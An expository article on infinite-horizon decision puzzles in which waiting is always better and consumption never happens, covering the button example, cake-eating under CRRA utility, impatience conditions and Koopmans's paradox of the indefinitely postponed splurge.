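# Endless deferral: infinite-horizon decision puzzles in which the best time to consume never comes

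## The puzzle in its simplest form

Endless deferral is the outcome in which an agent prefers waiting to consuming at every date and so never consumes. It can arise when a decision problem has no final period and each postponement improves what the agent could still have. Economists encountered it in models of saving and growth, where a whole society may keep putting off enjoying its capital. Philosophers have mostly approached it through stories about immortals and bargains with God or the devil. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) lists John Pollock's 1983 puzzle of the "EverBetter wine" and a 1988 "Devil's offer" as forerunners of its own examples. The paper added Satan's apple, in which Eve loses Eden by eating a series of pieces, each of which is sensible to eat on its own.

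All of these stories have more furniture than the puzzle needs. A button is enough.

### The button

An agent who will live forever may press a button once, at date 1, 2, 3 or any later date. Pressing at date t yields t units of utility, and never pressing yields none. Utility here measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, so more is always better, and a unit at date 1,000 is worth as much as a unit at date 1. The agent knows all this from the start.

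The agent has no best date to press. Pressing at date 6 yields one unit more than pressing at date 5, and for any date t, pressing at date t + 1 yields more. But always waiting for a better date seems to lead to never pressing, which is the worst option because it yields zero, less than even date 1.

The puzzle also arises when payoffs are bounded. Suppose the button instead pays 1 − (1/2)^t at date t, which is 0.5 at date 1, 0.75 at date 2, 0.875 at date 3, and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. Waiting from date t to date t + 1 adds only (1/2)^(t+1), which soon becomes minute but never becomes zero. Never pressing still pays nothing, so the same argument applies unchanged.

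The ceiling reduces the stakes. An agent who presses the bounded button at date 10 gets about 0.999, and no other plan could have brought even a thousandth of a unit more. An agent who presses the unbounded button at date 10 could have had 90 more units by waiting until date 100, or 990 more by waiting until date 1,000. Anyone who thinks utility must have an upper limit can therefore worry less about the puzzle, but still faces it.

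The supremum of the plans' values is the lowest number that none of them exceeds. It is also a maximum, the value of a best plan, only if some plan reaches it. For the bounded button the supremum is 1 and no plan reaches it, just as there is no largest number below 1. The unbounded button has no finite supremum. Feinberg and Huang, in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013), define an optimal policy as one whose value equals the supremum from every starting state, and note that under discounting such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. That guarantee doesn't cover the button, because although there are only two actions, press and wait, the state is different at each of infinitely many dates.

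### What it takes to make the puzzle

The puzzle requires three conditions: consuming later is always better, never consuming is bad, and there is no last date. If any one of them fails, a best plan exists.

The puzzle disappears if there is a last date. If the button stopped working after date 100, the agent should wait 99 times and then press. A problem's horizon is the span of time over which it runs. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in "Decision Processes", distinguishes an infinite horizon, where the process may go on forever, from an indefinite one, where the agent will eventually stop but doesn't know when. The button has an infinite horizon. An agent who knows that the button will stop working, but not when, faces a different problem, because every wait carries some risk of missing the last chance to press.

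That never is bad sounds too obvious to count as an assumption, but it is a separate one, and nothing in the payoffs for pressing settles it. Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* makes this explicit. A stopping problem there consists of what the agent observes, a reward for stopping at each stage, and one further reward for never stopping, which whoever poses the problem has to specify. In the book's house-selling example, each day's offer costs something to receive, so the reward for never selling is minus infinity. In another example the agent watches a fair coin and on stopping collects the proportion of heads so far. Never stopping pays one half, which is exactly the value toward which that proportion settles in the long run, so an agent who watches forever gets what the long run promised. The bounded button breaks this continuity. Its payoffs climb toward 1, and the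 payoff for waiting forever is 0. Had it been 1, never pressing would have been the best plan and the agent who waited forever would have chosen well. (The unbounded button falls outside Ferguson's theory altogether, because the book assumes that the rewards have an upper bound with a finite expected value.)

The remaining condition, that later is always better, depends on the agent's attitude to time. The discount factor, β, is the weight an agent gives to next period's utility relative to this period's. With β = 0.9, utility one period away counts for 0.9 times as much as utility now, and utility two periods away for 0.81 times as much. So far β has been 1, meaning no discounting. If β is 0.9 and the agent judges from date 0, the best time to press the bounded button is date 3, when pressing is worth about 0.64, more than at date 2 or date 4. The unbounded button is worth most at dates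 9 and 10, which tie at about 3.49. Any β below 1, however close, gives both buttons a best date, because the proportional gain from waiting one more period shrinks toward zero while the proportional loss from discounting stays the same.

Discounting does not always resolve the puzzle. Consider a store of grain that grows by 5% a year if nobody touches it, and an owner who must eat all of it in a single year and whose utility is simply the amount eaten. The gross return R, which is what one unit saved becomes after one period, is 1.05. If β is 0.97, each year's wait multiplies the value of the meal by 0.97 × 1.05, or about 1.02. Waiting another year is always better, so the owner faces the same problem as with the button. If β is 0.9, the product is 0.945 and the owner should eat at once. Whether the puzzle arises therefore depends on β as well as the return. The result may not hold for an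 owner who could eat a little each year and for whom a second helping is worth less than the first.

### Two failures

The button puzzle contains two problems that discussions of it often conflate. The first is that the set of available plans has no best member. The second comes from how an agent chooses, since one who takes the better-looking option at every step ends up with the worst outcome of all.

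The lack of a best option and ruin through endless deferral can each occur without the other. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God offers to let you live for any finite time you name. If longer is always better, no answer is best. But you choose only once, and if you say ten thousand years, you get ten thousand years. You might regret not saying twenty thousand, but you aren't ruined.

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a man called Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Saying "1" every time is a best plan, but no single answer affects whether he wins. Fred considers each occasion separately and is sure that his answer won't affect the later ones, so he is indifferent each time. He happens to say "0" every time and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues decline to call him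 irrational without knowing more. They say he was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but didn't. If he lacked that ability, or formed the intention and was unlucky, he made no irrational decision.

The distinction between a plan and a policy helps explain how the button leads to the bad ending. A plan is a complete course of action, which here is either a date for pressing the button or never pressing it. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. *Randomized Policy Optimization for Optimal Stopping* (2022) defines a policy for problems of this kind as a mapping from the current period and state to one of two actions, stop or continue. The agent then stops in the first period for which the rule gives "stop". The problem in that paper has a last period, but the button problem doesn't. "Wait, whatever the date" is therefore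 a well-formed policy under which the agent can go on forever without pressing the button.

Suppose that at each date the agent compares the payoff from pressing now with the payoffs it could get by waiting. At date 3, pressing the bounded button yields 0.875, but waiting could yield a payoff as close to 1 as the agent likes, so it waits. At date 4, pressing yields 0.9375, and the agent waits again for the same reason. Each comparison is correct in that better plans are still available. But at every date the agent counts the value of plans it will later abandon, so it never presses the button and receives nothing.

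It would be wrong to say that waiting dominates pressing here. One option dominates another if it does better whatever else happens or is chosen. Waiting at date 5 does better than pressing only if the agent presses later, and it does worse if the agent never presses. What beats pressing at date 5 is the whole plan of pressing at date 6. (Satan's apple is harsher in this respect: taking each piece really does dominate leaving it.)

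An agent that predicts its own later choices, instead of assuming they will be good ones, can see that always waiting is a mistake, but it still has no policy that it has reason to follow at every date. Suppose the agent knows its own policy and follows it only where doing so is the better choice, given what it will do afterwards. If the policy prescribes pressing at infinitely many dates, then at any one of them the agent knows that if it waits it will press later for more, so it should wait. If the policy prescribes pressing at only finitely many dates, or at none, then once any such dates have passed the agent knows that it will never press, so it should press immediately. Either way, there is some date at which the agent has reason to depart from its policy.

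An agent does much better if it can bind itself, that is, fix its later choices now so that it cannot revise them. It can set the date at 1,000 and collect 1,000 units. It still has no best date to choose, but it avoids waiting forever.

### Why this is not procrastination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls any case in which a series of choices serves someone badly, although each choice seems to serve them well, a "dynamic choice problem". Ordinary procrastination and endless deferral are both dynamic choice problems, but their mechanisms differ, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

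Economists usually explain procrastination by present bias, an extra weight on the current moment that makes people reverse their own earlier plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on February 1, but that most people are apt to put the work off when April 1 arrives. This happens if, for example, everything later than today counts for half. In February both dates are in the future, so the comparison is 3.5 against 4 and the person prefers the earlier date. On April 1 the comparison is 7 against 4, so the person now prefers the later date, even though the task hasn't changed.

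The agent at the unbounded button, by contrast, has time-consistent preferences, meaning that they do not change merely because time passes (Cheung 2024). At date 1 it prefers pressing at date 101, for 101 units, to pressing at date 100, for 100 units. At date 100 it still has this preference, by the same margin. At each step the agent does what its earlier self would have wanted, yet it never presses the button and so gets nothing.

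The button agent also has an orderly ranking, with later pressing dates above earlier ones and any pressing date above never. The ranking has no loops, but it has no top option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, whose preferences are stable but do form a loop. He gets $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel, and he ends in agony. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he prefers the bottom setting to the top one.

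The waiting that leads to endless deferral can be sensible, as another example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows. A moviegoer has a coupon for one film, to use on one of the next four Saturdays, and the films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A time-consistent moviegoer correctly waits for the fourth film. With a present bias of one half, a moviegoer who doesn't foresee their own weakness gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. One who does foresee it goes to the worst film, on the first Saturday, because they expect to give in the following week anyway. When the reward is immediate, present bias makes people act too early.

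If the coupon never expires and the cinema shows a better film every week forever, the patient moviegoer, who did best of the three, never sees a film. Present bias can even protect against this endless waiting. Someone who gives half weight to everything after today would press the bounded button at date 1, because it yields 0.5 immediately and every later date, at half weight, is worth less than 0.5.

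## Eating a cake that grows: when a return above the discount rate is enough

The grain owner in the previous section had to eat the whole store in a single year. If the owner may eat any amount in any year, the problem becomes what economists call cake-eating, which the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) presents as the simplest trade-off between present and future consumption. The agent starts with wealth W and has no other income. Each period it eats an amount c, up to its whole wealth, and the rest grows by the gross return R, leaving R(W − c) for the next period. It tries to maximize the sum of utilities u(c) over infinitely many periods, where utility t periods away gets the weight β^t.

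A return above the discount rate is enough to make one kind of agent put off eating forever, but this is not true of every agent. The discount rate ρ is defined by β = 1/(1 + ρ), so a return above it means that βR is above 1. A unit saved then grows faster than its weight shrinks.

### Linear utility

Suppose utility is the amount eaten, as it was for the grain owner. Waiting until date t and then eating everything is worth (βR)^t W today. If βR is above 1, this value grows without limit as t increases, so no date is best.

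Letting the agent eat the cake in portions changes nothing here. Each crumb is worth more if the agent leaves it for another year, whatever happens to the other crumbs, so the agent has no reason to eat one now and save the rest. The grain owner's trouble came from valuing the thousandth sack eaten in a year as highly as the first, not from having to eat everything at once.

### When the second helping is worth less

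Economists usually write the utility of consuming c as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where the curvature γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as c rises. Utility is linear at γ = 0. At γ = 1 the formula is undefined, and the logarithm of c is used instead. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ), so doubling c cuts that value to about 71% if γ is 0.5, to half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. Parker (2019), in *Optimizing the Saving Decision in a Growth Model*, describes γ as the strength of a preference for smooth consumption. Someone with a high γ dislikes consuming a lot one year and very little the next.

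Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* derives the best plan for this utility function, and for a cake the derivation takes two steps. Suppose the agent has a best plan, under which it eats c today and c′ next period. If it moves a crumb from today's meal to the next one, it loses c^(−γ) per unit moved. The crumb grows by the factor R, each resulting unit is worth c′^(−γ), and the agent discounts that by β, so it gains βR × c′^(−γ). Gain and loss must be equal, or moving crumbs in one direction or the other would improve the plan. Setting them equal gives

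c′/c = (βR)^(1/γ).

Meals therefore grow by the same factor every period. Call it g.

The second step is to find the largest first meal the agent can afford. A meal of size c at date t costs c/R^t of today's cake, because that is how much the agent must set aside now. A first meal c followed by meals that grow by g costs c, then c(g/R), then c(g/R)^2, and so on. If g is below R, these costs add up to c/(1 − g/R). The agent can spend W in all, so the first meal is W(1 − g/R), and since the agent faces the same problem again next period with whatever cake it has left, it eats the same share every time:

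share eaten each period = 1 − (βR)^(1/γ)/R.

If g is equal to R or larger, the costs never add up to a finite number, and even the smallest first meal commits the agent to a series of meals that no cake can pay for. The share is positive only if (βR)^(1/γ) is below R, which is the same as requiring that

βR^(1−γ) is below 1.

This is the impatience condition.

The crumb argument shows only that small shifts between neighbouring periods don't help, but larger shifts don't help either. Under this plan, a unit of today's cake adds the same extra utility whenever the agent eats it. Each further mouthful at a given date adds less utility than the one before, so any rearrangement removes mouthfuls worth at least that much per unit of today's cake and adds mouthfuls worth at most that much.

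In terms of rates, the condition is roughly that the discount rate must exceed (1 − γ) times the net return. At γ = 0, this is the tempting rule of comparing the return with the discount rate. At γ = 0.5, the discount rate must exceed only half the return. At γ = 1, any positive discount rate is enough, and above γ = 1, the agent needs no discounting if the cake grows.

### One late splurge

Suppose γ is below 1 and the agent eats nothing until date T, then eats the whole cake. By then the cake has grown to R^T W, and the discounted utility of eating it is (βR^(1−γ))^T times the utility of eating the whole cake today. If βR^(1−γ) is above 1, this discounted utility grows without limit as T increases. Any plan with finite total utility is therefore worse than waiting long enough and eating everything at once.

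With γ = 0.5, R = 1.05 and β = 0.99, the factor is about 1.014, so each additional year of waiting makes the splurge about 1.4% more valuable, no matter how long one has already waited.

The word "finite" in that proof matters because some plans have infinite total utility. If an agent with these numbers ate 1% of its cake every year, the cake would grow by almost 4% a year, and each year's meal would add more utility than the last, even after discounting. The same is true of any constant share below about 2.8%. Total utility can't rank these plans because it is infinite for all of them. Comparing running totals year by year ranks more of them, but no plan comes out best. The cake can't sustain meals that grow by g forever, so every feasible plan has two neighbouring years whose combined utility would rise if some cake were moved from one to the other. The changed plan's running total would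 then stay ahead of the original's for good.

So there are many excellent plans but no best one. An agent that settled on 1% a year would eat larger and larger meals forever. It would go hungry only if it kept exchanging its plan for a more patient one.

### A high return doesn't settle the matter

The return is 5% in every row below, and in every row it is above the discount rate.

| γ | β | βR^(1−γ) | Share eaten each year | Yearly growth of meals |
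|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1.019 | no best plan | |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.014 | no best plan | |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.994 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.952 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

In the special case of logarithmic utility (γ = 1), R drops out of the formula and the agent eats a share 1 − β of its cake each year. An agent with β = 0.97 eats 3% whether the return is 5% or 500%. A higher return makes saving more productive, which is a reason to eat less now (the substitution effect). It also makes the agent richer later, when extra consumption will be worth less to it, which is a reason to eat more now (the income effect). At γ = 1 the two effects cancel exactly.

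When γ is above 1, the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If the return rises from 5% to 10%, the agent with γ = 2 and no discounting eats 4.7% of its cake instead of 2.4%. When γ is below 1, the substitution effect is larger, and only then can a high return leave the agent without a best plan. The agent with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.97 eats 1.2% at a return of 5% and about 0.3% at 6%, and it has no best plan once the return passes roughly 6.3%.

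Ludwig von Mises, an economist of the Austrian school, argued in *Human Action* (1949) that someone who did not prefer earlier satisfaction to later would put off consumption forever. Such a person would save today and save again tomorrow, when the choice would be the same. As evidence that people do prefer earlier satisfaction, Mises pointed out that they spend 100 dollars they could have turned into 104 by next year.

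The last row of the table is a counterexample to Mises's conclusion. That agent gives next year's utility full weight and still eats. Its next meal will be 2.5% larger, and at γ = 2 this makes an extra mouthful worth about 5% less, which cancels the 5% return. Someone who spends the 100 dollars may do so because they expect to be better off next year. Mises's conclusion holds for a growing cake if the agent is perfectly patient and γ is 1 or less, because βR^(1−γ) is then at least 1. But this condition depends on curvature as well as patience, and his argument doesn't account for curvature.

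Olson and Bailey (1981), in *Positive Time Preference*, put a similar argument in modern form. In Potužák's account, an agent who doesn't discount should arrange its consumption so that marginal utility at date T is 1/R^T of today's. Over an endless future that ratio falls to zero. This seems to require cutting present consumption to almost nothing, and since people visibly don't do that, they must discount. But the ratio also falls to zero if today's meal is ordinary and later meals grow without limit, as they do for the agent with γ = 2. Olson and Bailey allowed for an exception when marginal utility falls drastically and income rises over time. In *Zero time preference and eternal postponement of consumption* (2017), Potužák argues that the rising income is unnecessary. The cake problem supports this, because the agent's only income is the return on its cake.

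### A cake that does not grow

The curvature of the utility function can also create the problem. Take a cake that doesn't grow, so R = 1, and an agent that doesn't discount, so β = 1. Assume that eating nothing yields zero utility and that each mouthful in a meal adds less utility than the one before, both of which Kumar (2005) describes as customary in cake-eating problems. A meal is worth the same on day 50 as on day 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting, but it does gain by spreading the cake out. Two half-sized meals on different days are worth more than one full meal, because the second half of a meal adds less than the first.

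With γ = 0.5 and a cake of 100 units, eating it all on one day yields 20 units of utility. Four equal meals on separate days yield 40, a hundred yield 200, and ten thousand yield 2,000. Adding days raises total utility but shrinks each meal towards zero, so the limit of these plans is to eat nothing on any day, which yields zero utility.

This can happen even when total utility is bounded. If a meal of size c is worth the logarithm of 1 + c, a hundred equal meals yield about 69 and ten thousand yield about 99.5. The supremum is 100 and no plan attains it, as with the bounded button. A plan that never finishes the cake, such as eating half of what is left each day, is not optimal either, because evening out two unequal meals always improves a plan, and infinitely many equal meals would need an infinite cake.

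Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, credit a 1967 paper by Gale with the result that a single eater who doesn't discount the future can improve on any plan for consuming the resource. This result limits a popular reply to Mises. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), imagines someone stranded on an island for two days with two bananas. He argues that a perfectly patient person would eat one a day, so diminishing marginal utility is enough to make people consume now, even without time preference. That is correct for two days, but if the bananas never spoiled and the days never ended, diminishing marginal utility would lead the castaway to cut ever thinner slices.

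Mitra and Sorger also found that sharing the cake can solve the problem. In their model, several agents who don't discount the future eat from one cake, and each chooses what share of the remainder to take as a best response to the others. An equilibrium exists if γ is low enough for the number of eaters. With three eaters and γ = 0.5, their equation implies that each takes a quarter of what is left every period. The other two therefore remove half the remaining cake each period, so for any one eater, leaving cake uneaten is like investing at a gross return of 0.5. That return satisfies the impatience condition, since βR^(1−γ) is about 0.71, which is below 1.

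Competition gives the agents a definite answer by removing any reason to wait, but it leaves them much worse off. Starting from 100 units of cake, each eater ends up with 20 units of utility. If they had divided the cake into thirds and each had spread their third over a hundred periods, each would have had about 115.

### Impatience conditions and the AK model

An agent could be called "patient" for three different reasons, because it has a high β, because its consumption rises over time or because it puts off consuming forever. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, ask economists to say which kind of patience they mean when they use the word. Their definitions use the factor (βR)^(1/γ), which is g in the derivation above. An agent is absolutely impatient if g is below 1, so that its consumption falls over time, return impatient if g is below R,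 and growth impatient if g is below the growth factor of its income from work. A cake-eater has no such income, so the requirement for a cake is return impatience, which is the impatience condition written another way.

Many models of saving assume absolute impatience, meaning that βR is below 1. Carroll and Shanker, following an observation by Szeidl, stress that this assumption is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for a sensible solution. The table above shows that a cake-eater can have a best plan without it. It also isn't enough if the cake spoils. If the cake loses a tenth of its size each year (R = 0.9), with β = 0.95 and γ = 2, then βR is 0.855, well below 1, but βR^(1−γ) is about 1.06. The agent wants its meals to shrink by no more than 7.5% a year, but the cake shrinks by 10% even if nobody eats any, so the agent has no best plan.

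Carroll and Shanker treat the infinite-horizon problem as the limit of finite problems whose last period moves further and further away. If return impatience fails, the limiting rule is to consume nothing at every level of wealth. The agent then defers consumption forever, even though in each of the finite problems the agent eventually eats everything.

The same inequality appears in growth theory. In an AK model, output is a constant A times the capital stock K, so capital never has diminishing returns (the next section covers economies in which it does). A planner divides output between consumption and new capital. Johns Hopkins University's *The Rebelo AK Growth Model*, which presents Sergio Rebelo's 1991 version, gives the planner's preferred growth rate as (A − ρ)/γ and requires it to be below A. It equates this requirement with the impatience condition in the consumer's problem, since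 A corresponds to the interest rate and the capital stock to the cake.

In this model, the planner saves a share of output equal to the growth rate divided by A, so the restriction means that this share must be below 100%. With A = 5%, no discounting and γ = 2, the planner wants growth of 2.5% and saves half of output. With γ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3%, it wants growth of 4% and saves 80%. If the discount rate is instead 1%, it wants growth of 8%, which would require saving 160% of output and therefore negative consumption today. Economists who impose the restriction are choosing parameters for which the model has a solution, not showing that every patient society must satisfy it.

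### Which case people are in

The results so far depend on whether γ is above or below 1, and economists have tried to measure it many times. They usually report its inverse, 1/γ, called the "elasticity of intertemporal substitution", which measures how readily people shift consumption over time when the return changes. An elasticity above 1 means that γ is below 1, in the dangerous range.

Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 published studies. Researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, and Havranek calculates that this raises the average estimate by about 0.5. After correction, estimates from data on whole economies average zero. Those from data on households that own assets average 0.3 to 0.4, which puts γ between about 2.5 and 3.3. Havranek considers any elasticity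 above 0.8 inconsistent with most of the evidence. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) arrived at an elasticity of about 0.1, or a γ near 10, and described this as low but not unprecedented.

On these figures, most people are well inside the safe range. They would eat some of a growing cake each year at any positive return, even if they did not discount the future.

The margin is narrower for the rich. Havránek, Horváth and colleagues, in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found higher elasticities in rich countries and among wealthy households and asset holders. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, draws on this work and sets its curvature parameter at 1.5, partly to account for fast expected income growth. It starts from an average US elasticity of 0.594 and estimates from the cross-country evidence that each doubling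 of income per person adds roughly 0.13. Extrapolating that pattern would take the elasticity past 1 once people were about nine times richer. This goes far beyond the differences between countries, and the starting figure looks high given the bias Havránek found. If the pattern did hold, though, economic growth might bring a society into the range where the puzzle arises.

The cake problem contains no risk, so the relevant estimates of γ are the ones based on substitution over time. In the utility function used here, γ also governs aversion to risk, but real people's attitudes to risk and to substitution over time can differ. Measuring γ by risk aversion brings people closer to the borderline value of 1, at which an agent has a best plan only if it discounts. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) gathers 1,021 estimates from studies that separate the two attitudes.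 After correcting for publication bias, it puts average risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

People also seem to discount heavily. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of experiments by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, reports a corrected average discount rate of 0.33 a year. If that rate applies to utility, β is about 0.75, and even someone with linear utility would eat the whole cake at once unless it grew by more than a third every year.

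## A growing economy and the indefinitely postponed splurge

Unlike a cake that grows by 5% a year whatever its size, the capital of a real economy usually earns a lower return as it builds up. A farm's tenth tractor adds much less to the harvest than its first. A society that keeps saving therefore has less and less to gain by waiting longer. In the standard model of economic growth, this is enough to prevent endless deferral, even if the society doesn't discount the future. But *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (Koopmans, 1965) showed that it is not enough if a society that doesn't discount the future also weights each generation by its size and its population grows forever.

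### Adding up utility without discounting

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount the utility of later generations, calling the practice "ethically indefensible". Cai and Nitta quote this verdict in *Treating the Future Equally*, along with similar ones from later economists. Without discounting, though, many paths have infinite total utility, as some plans for the cake did, so they can't be ranked by their totals.

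Ramsey got round this by assuming a highest attainable level of utility, which he called bliss, and adding up how far each path fell short of it over time. In Koopmans's description, an economy reaches bliss when people have all the consumption they want or when more capital would add nothing to output, whichever happens first. The best path is the one with the smallest total shortfall.

Suppose bliss is 10 units of utility a year. Path A falls short of bliss by 4 units in the first year, and its shortfall halves every year after that. Path B falls short by 3 units in the first year, and its shortfall shrinks by a quarter every year after that. A's shortfalls add up to 8 and B's to 12, so A is better, although its first generation is worse off. A path that stays at 9 units forever falls short by 1 every year. Its shortfalls have no finite sum, so it is worse than both.

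Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed another method in 1965, the overtaking criterion, which doesn't need a bliss level. One path beats another if its running total of utility eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. In the example, B leads for three years, then A passes it in the fourth and keeps the lead. Neither method ranks every pair of paths. For instance, if two running totals trade the lead forever, neither path overtakes the other.

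### The golden rule

Ramsey assumed a constant population. In Koopmans's model the population grows at a steady rate, and newcomers arrive without capital, so the economy must use part of its output to equip them. The rest is available for consumption.

Suppose output per person is 0.6 times the square root of capital per person, and the population grows by 3% a year. The table shows what happens if the economy holds capital per person at various levels.

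| Capital per person | Output per person | Spent on equipping newcomers | Left to consume | Return on one more unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 6% |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 225 | 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 2% |
| 400 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.5% |

The highest consumption per person that this economy can sustain forever is 3, with 100 units of capital per person. Economists call this the golden rule, and it occurs where the return on capital equals the population growth rate. Below 100 units, an extra unit per person yields more output than is needed to provide newcomers with the same extra unit, while above 100 it yields less. At 400 units, equipping newcomers takes all output and leaves nothing to consume.

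Staying above the golden rule forever is wasteful. Debraj Ray states the general result in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*. If capital stays above the golden rule in the long run, some other path provides at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. The society with 225 units per person could eat 125 of them now and then consume 3 a year instead of 2.25.

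Koopmans replaced bliss with the golden rule as the benchmark. He measured each path by adding up the differences between its utility per person and the golden-rule level over time. He proved that no feasible path can get more than a fixed amount ahead of the golden rule, however long it runs. Some paths fall infinitely far behind. Among the rest there is a best one, on which capital moves steadily towards its golden-rule level.

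A society that starts with 25 units per person therefore consumes less than 2.25 at first and builds up its capital, which lowers the return from 6% towards 3%. Equipping newcomers takes 3 percentage points of that return, so the net gain per person from waiting falls from 3% a year towards zero. With a constant return, as in the growing cake, the gain from waiting would be the same however much the society had already saved. Koopmans notes that Tinbergen in 1960 and Chakravarty in 1962 had already encountered the lack of a best path in undiscounted models where capital alone has constant returns.

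Discounting makes the build-up stop sooner. If this society discounts each generation's utility by 3% a year, it stops accumulating once the return is 6%, so it keeps its 25 units and consumes 2.25 forever. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Discounting denies distant generations a permanently higher standard of living, but providing it would require a substantial sacrifice now.

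### Why the discount rate can't go below zero

Koopmans found that this model has a best path at a discount rate of zero but not at a negative rate, which gives later generations more weight than earlier ones.

The reason is easiest to see at the golden rule. Suppose everyone gives up one unit of consumption, raising capital per person from 100 to 101. The extra unit yields almost exactly 3% a year, which is what is needed to give each newcomer an extra unit too. The extra unit per person is therefore still there a hundred years later, and any generation along the way can consume it. Each of its members then gains as much as each member of the first generation gave up.

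If all generations have equal weight, the sacrifice and the reward cancel out, so the society has no reason to make the sacrifice. If later generations have even slightly more weight, the reward exceeds the sacrifice after a long enough wait and keeps growing with further delay, so there is no best date to collect it. Koopmans showed more generally that, under a negative discount rate, there is no upper limit to how much a feasible path can gain over the golden rule.

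### Counting people instead of generations

A negative discount rate, which gives later generations more weight, follows from the ordinary idea that fairness means counting each person equally. In a growing population, later generations have more members, so if each generation had equal weight, a person born later would count for less than a person born earlier.

In the Nobel lecture, Koopmans describes an argument against this by Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz. In their example, one government rules two islands with different populations. To avoid discriminating between the inhabitants, it must multiply each island's utility per person by its population before adding the two. If this is right for islands, it seems right for generations too. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, also finds weighting by population more compelling,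 arguing that a benevolent planner cares more about people than about periods of time.

With the population growing by 3% a year, weighting generations by their size has the same effect as discounting their utility per person at minus 3%. The sacrifice at the golden rule is now worthwhile. After 23 years, twice as many people can each consume the extra unit. After a century there are about 20 times as many, and after two centuries about 400 times. The extra unit shrinks a little over time because the return on it is slightly below 3%, but it shrinks far more slowly than the population grows. Koopmans used "splurge" for a burst of consumption funded by running down savings. Here a later splurge always benefits more people, so postponing it is always better. Shiell quotes Koopmans's name for this result, "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

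Discounting can restore a best path, but only if the discount rate is at least as high as the rate of population growth. If both rates are 3%, a person living a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a person living today, but there are about 20 times as many people. Each generation then has equal weight again, which is the arrangement the islands argument was meant to replace. Koopmans concluded that there seems to be no way to give equal weight to everyone who will ever live if the population grows indefinitely.

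### Shiell's proof

Koopmans proved this by showing that the gains have no upper limit. Shiell's proof starts with societies that last a known number of years, T, and shows what happens to consumption as T grows.

For any finite T, the problem has a best path. The society uses up all its capital by the last day, since leftover capital would benefit nobody. Before then, consumption per person follows the same rule as the cake-eater's meals, because the planner can take a unit from someone today, invest it and give the proceeds to someone next year whose utility counts just as much. If r is the current return on capital, consumption per person must grow at about r/γ.

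If generations had equal weight, consumption per person would grow at a rate of about (r − 3%)/γ, because each person in next year's larger generation would count for 3% less. That rate is zero at the golden rule, where r is 3%, so the economy can settle there. When people have equal weight, consumption per person has to keep growing as long as capital yields any return. Capital always yields a return in this model, so the economy can never settle.

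All the finite-horizon paths therefore have a similar shape when the horizon is long. Consumption starts low and rises as capital builds up, until it exceeds what the economy can sustain and the society runs its capital down to nothing in a final splurge. Shiell shows that a society with a longer horizon consumes less than one with a shorter horizon at every date they share. As T grows without limit, consumption at any given date falls to zero. Capital per person approaches the level at which equipping newcomers absorbs all output, which is 400 in the example.

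The example also shows how quickly initial consumption shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Capital per person can't rise above 400 if it starts below that, so the return never falls below 1.5%. With γ = 2, consumption per person must then grow by at least 0.75% a year until the end. In the final year it can't exceed 403 units, which is the largest possible capital stock plus the most that production could add after equipping newcomers. A society that will last a thousand years therefore starts with consumption of less than 0.23 per person, and one that will last two thousand years starts with less than 0.00013, although either could eventually have sustained 3.

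Each of these paths is the best for its own horizon, but as the horizon lengthens they approach the worst path, on which nobody ever consumes. This doesn't happen in every undiscounted model. Cai and Nitta give two conditions under which the limit of the finite-horizon solutions is the best path by the overtaking criterion. The limit is also the best path in Koopmans's model without population weights.

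The paradox also arises when the world never ends. Shiell considers paths that build capital up beyond the golden-rule level, splurge until it is back at that level, and then stay there forever. Postponing the splurge improves any such path.

### Why a ceiling on utility doesn't help

In Shiell's model, each person's utility has an upper bound, however large the splurge. But the number of people who enjoy the splurge can grow without limit, and so can their total utility. Postponing it is therefore worthwhile even if it adds only a little to each person's utility, because more and more people receive that gain.

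Strong curvature doesn't help either. It helped the patient cake-eater because meals could grow without limit. In Koopmans's model, diminishing returns limit consumption per person, so an extra unit per person never becomes worthless, and the number of people who could receive it keeps rising.

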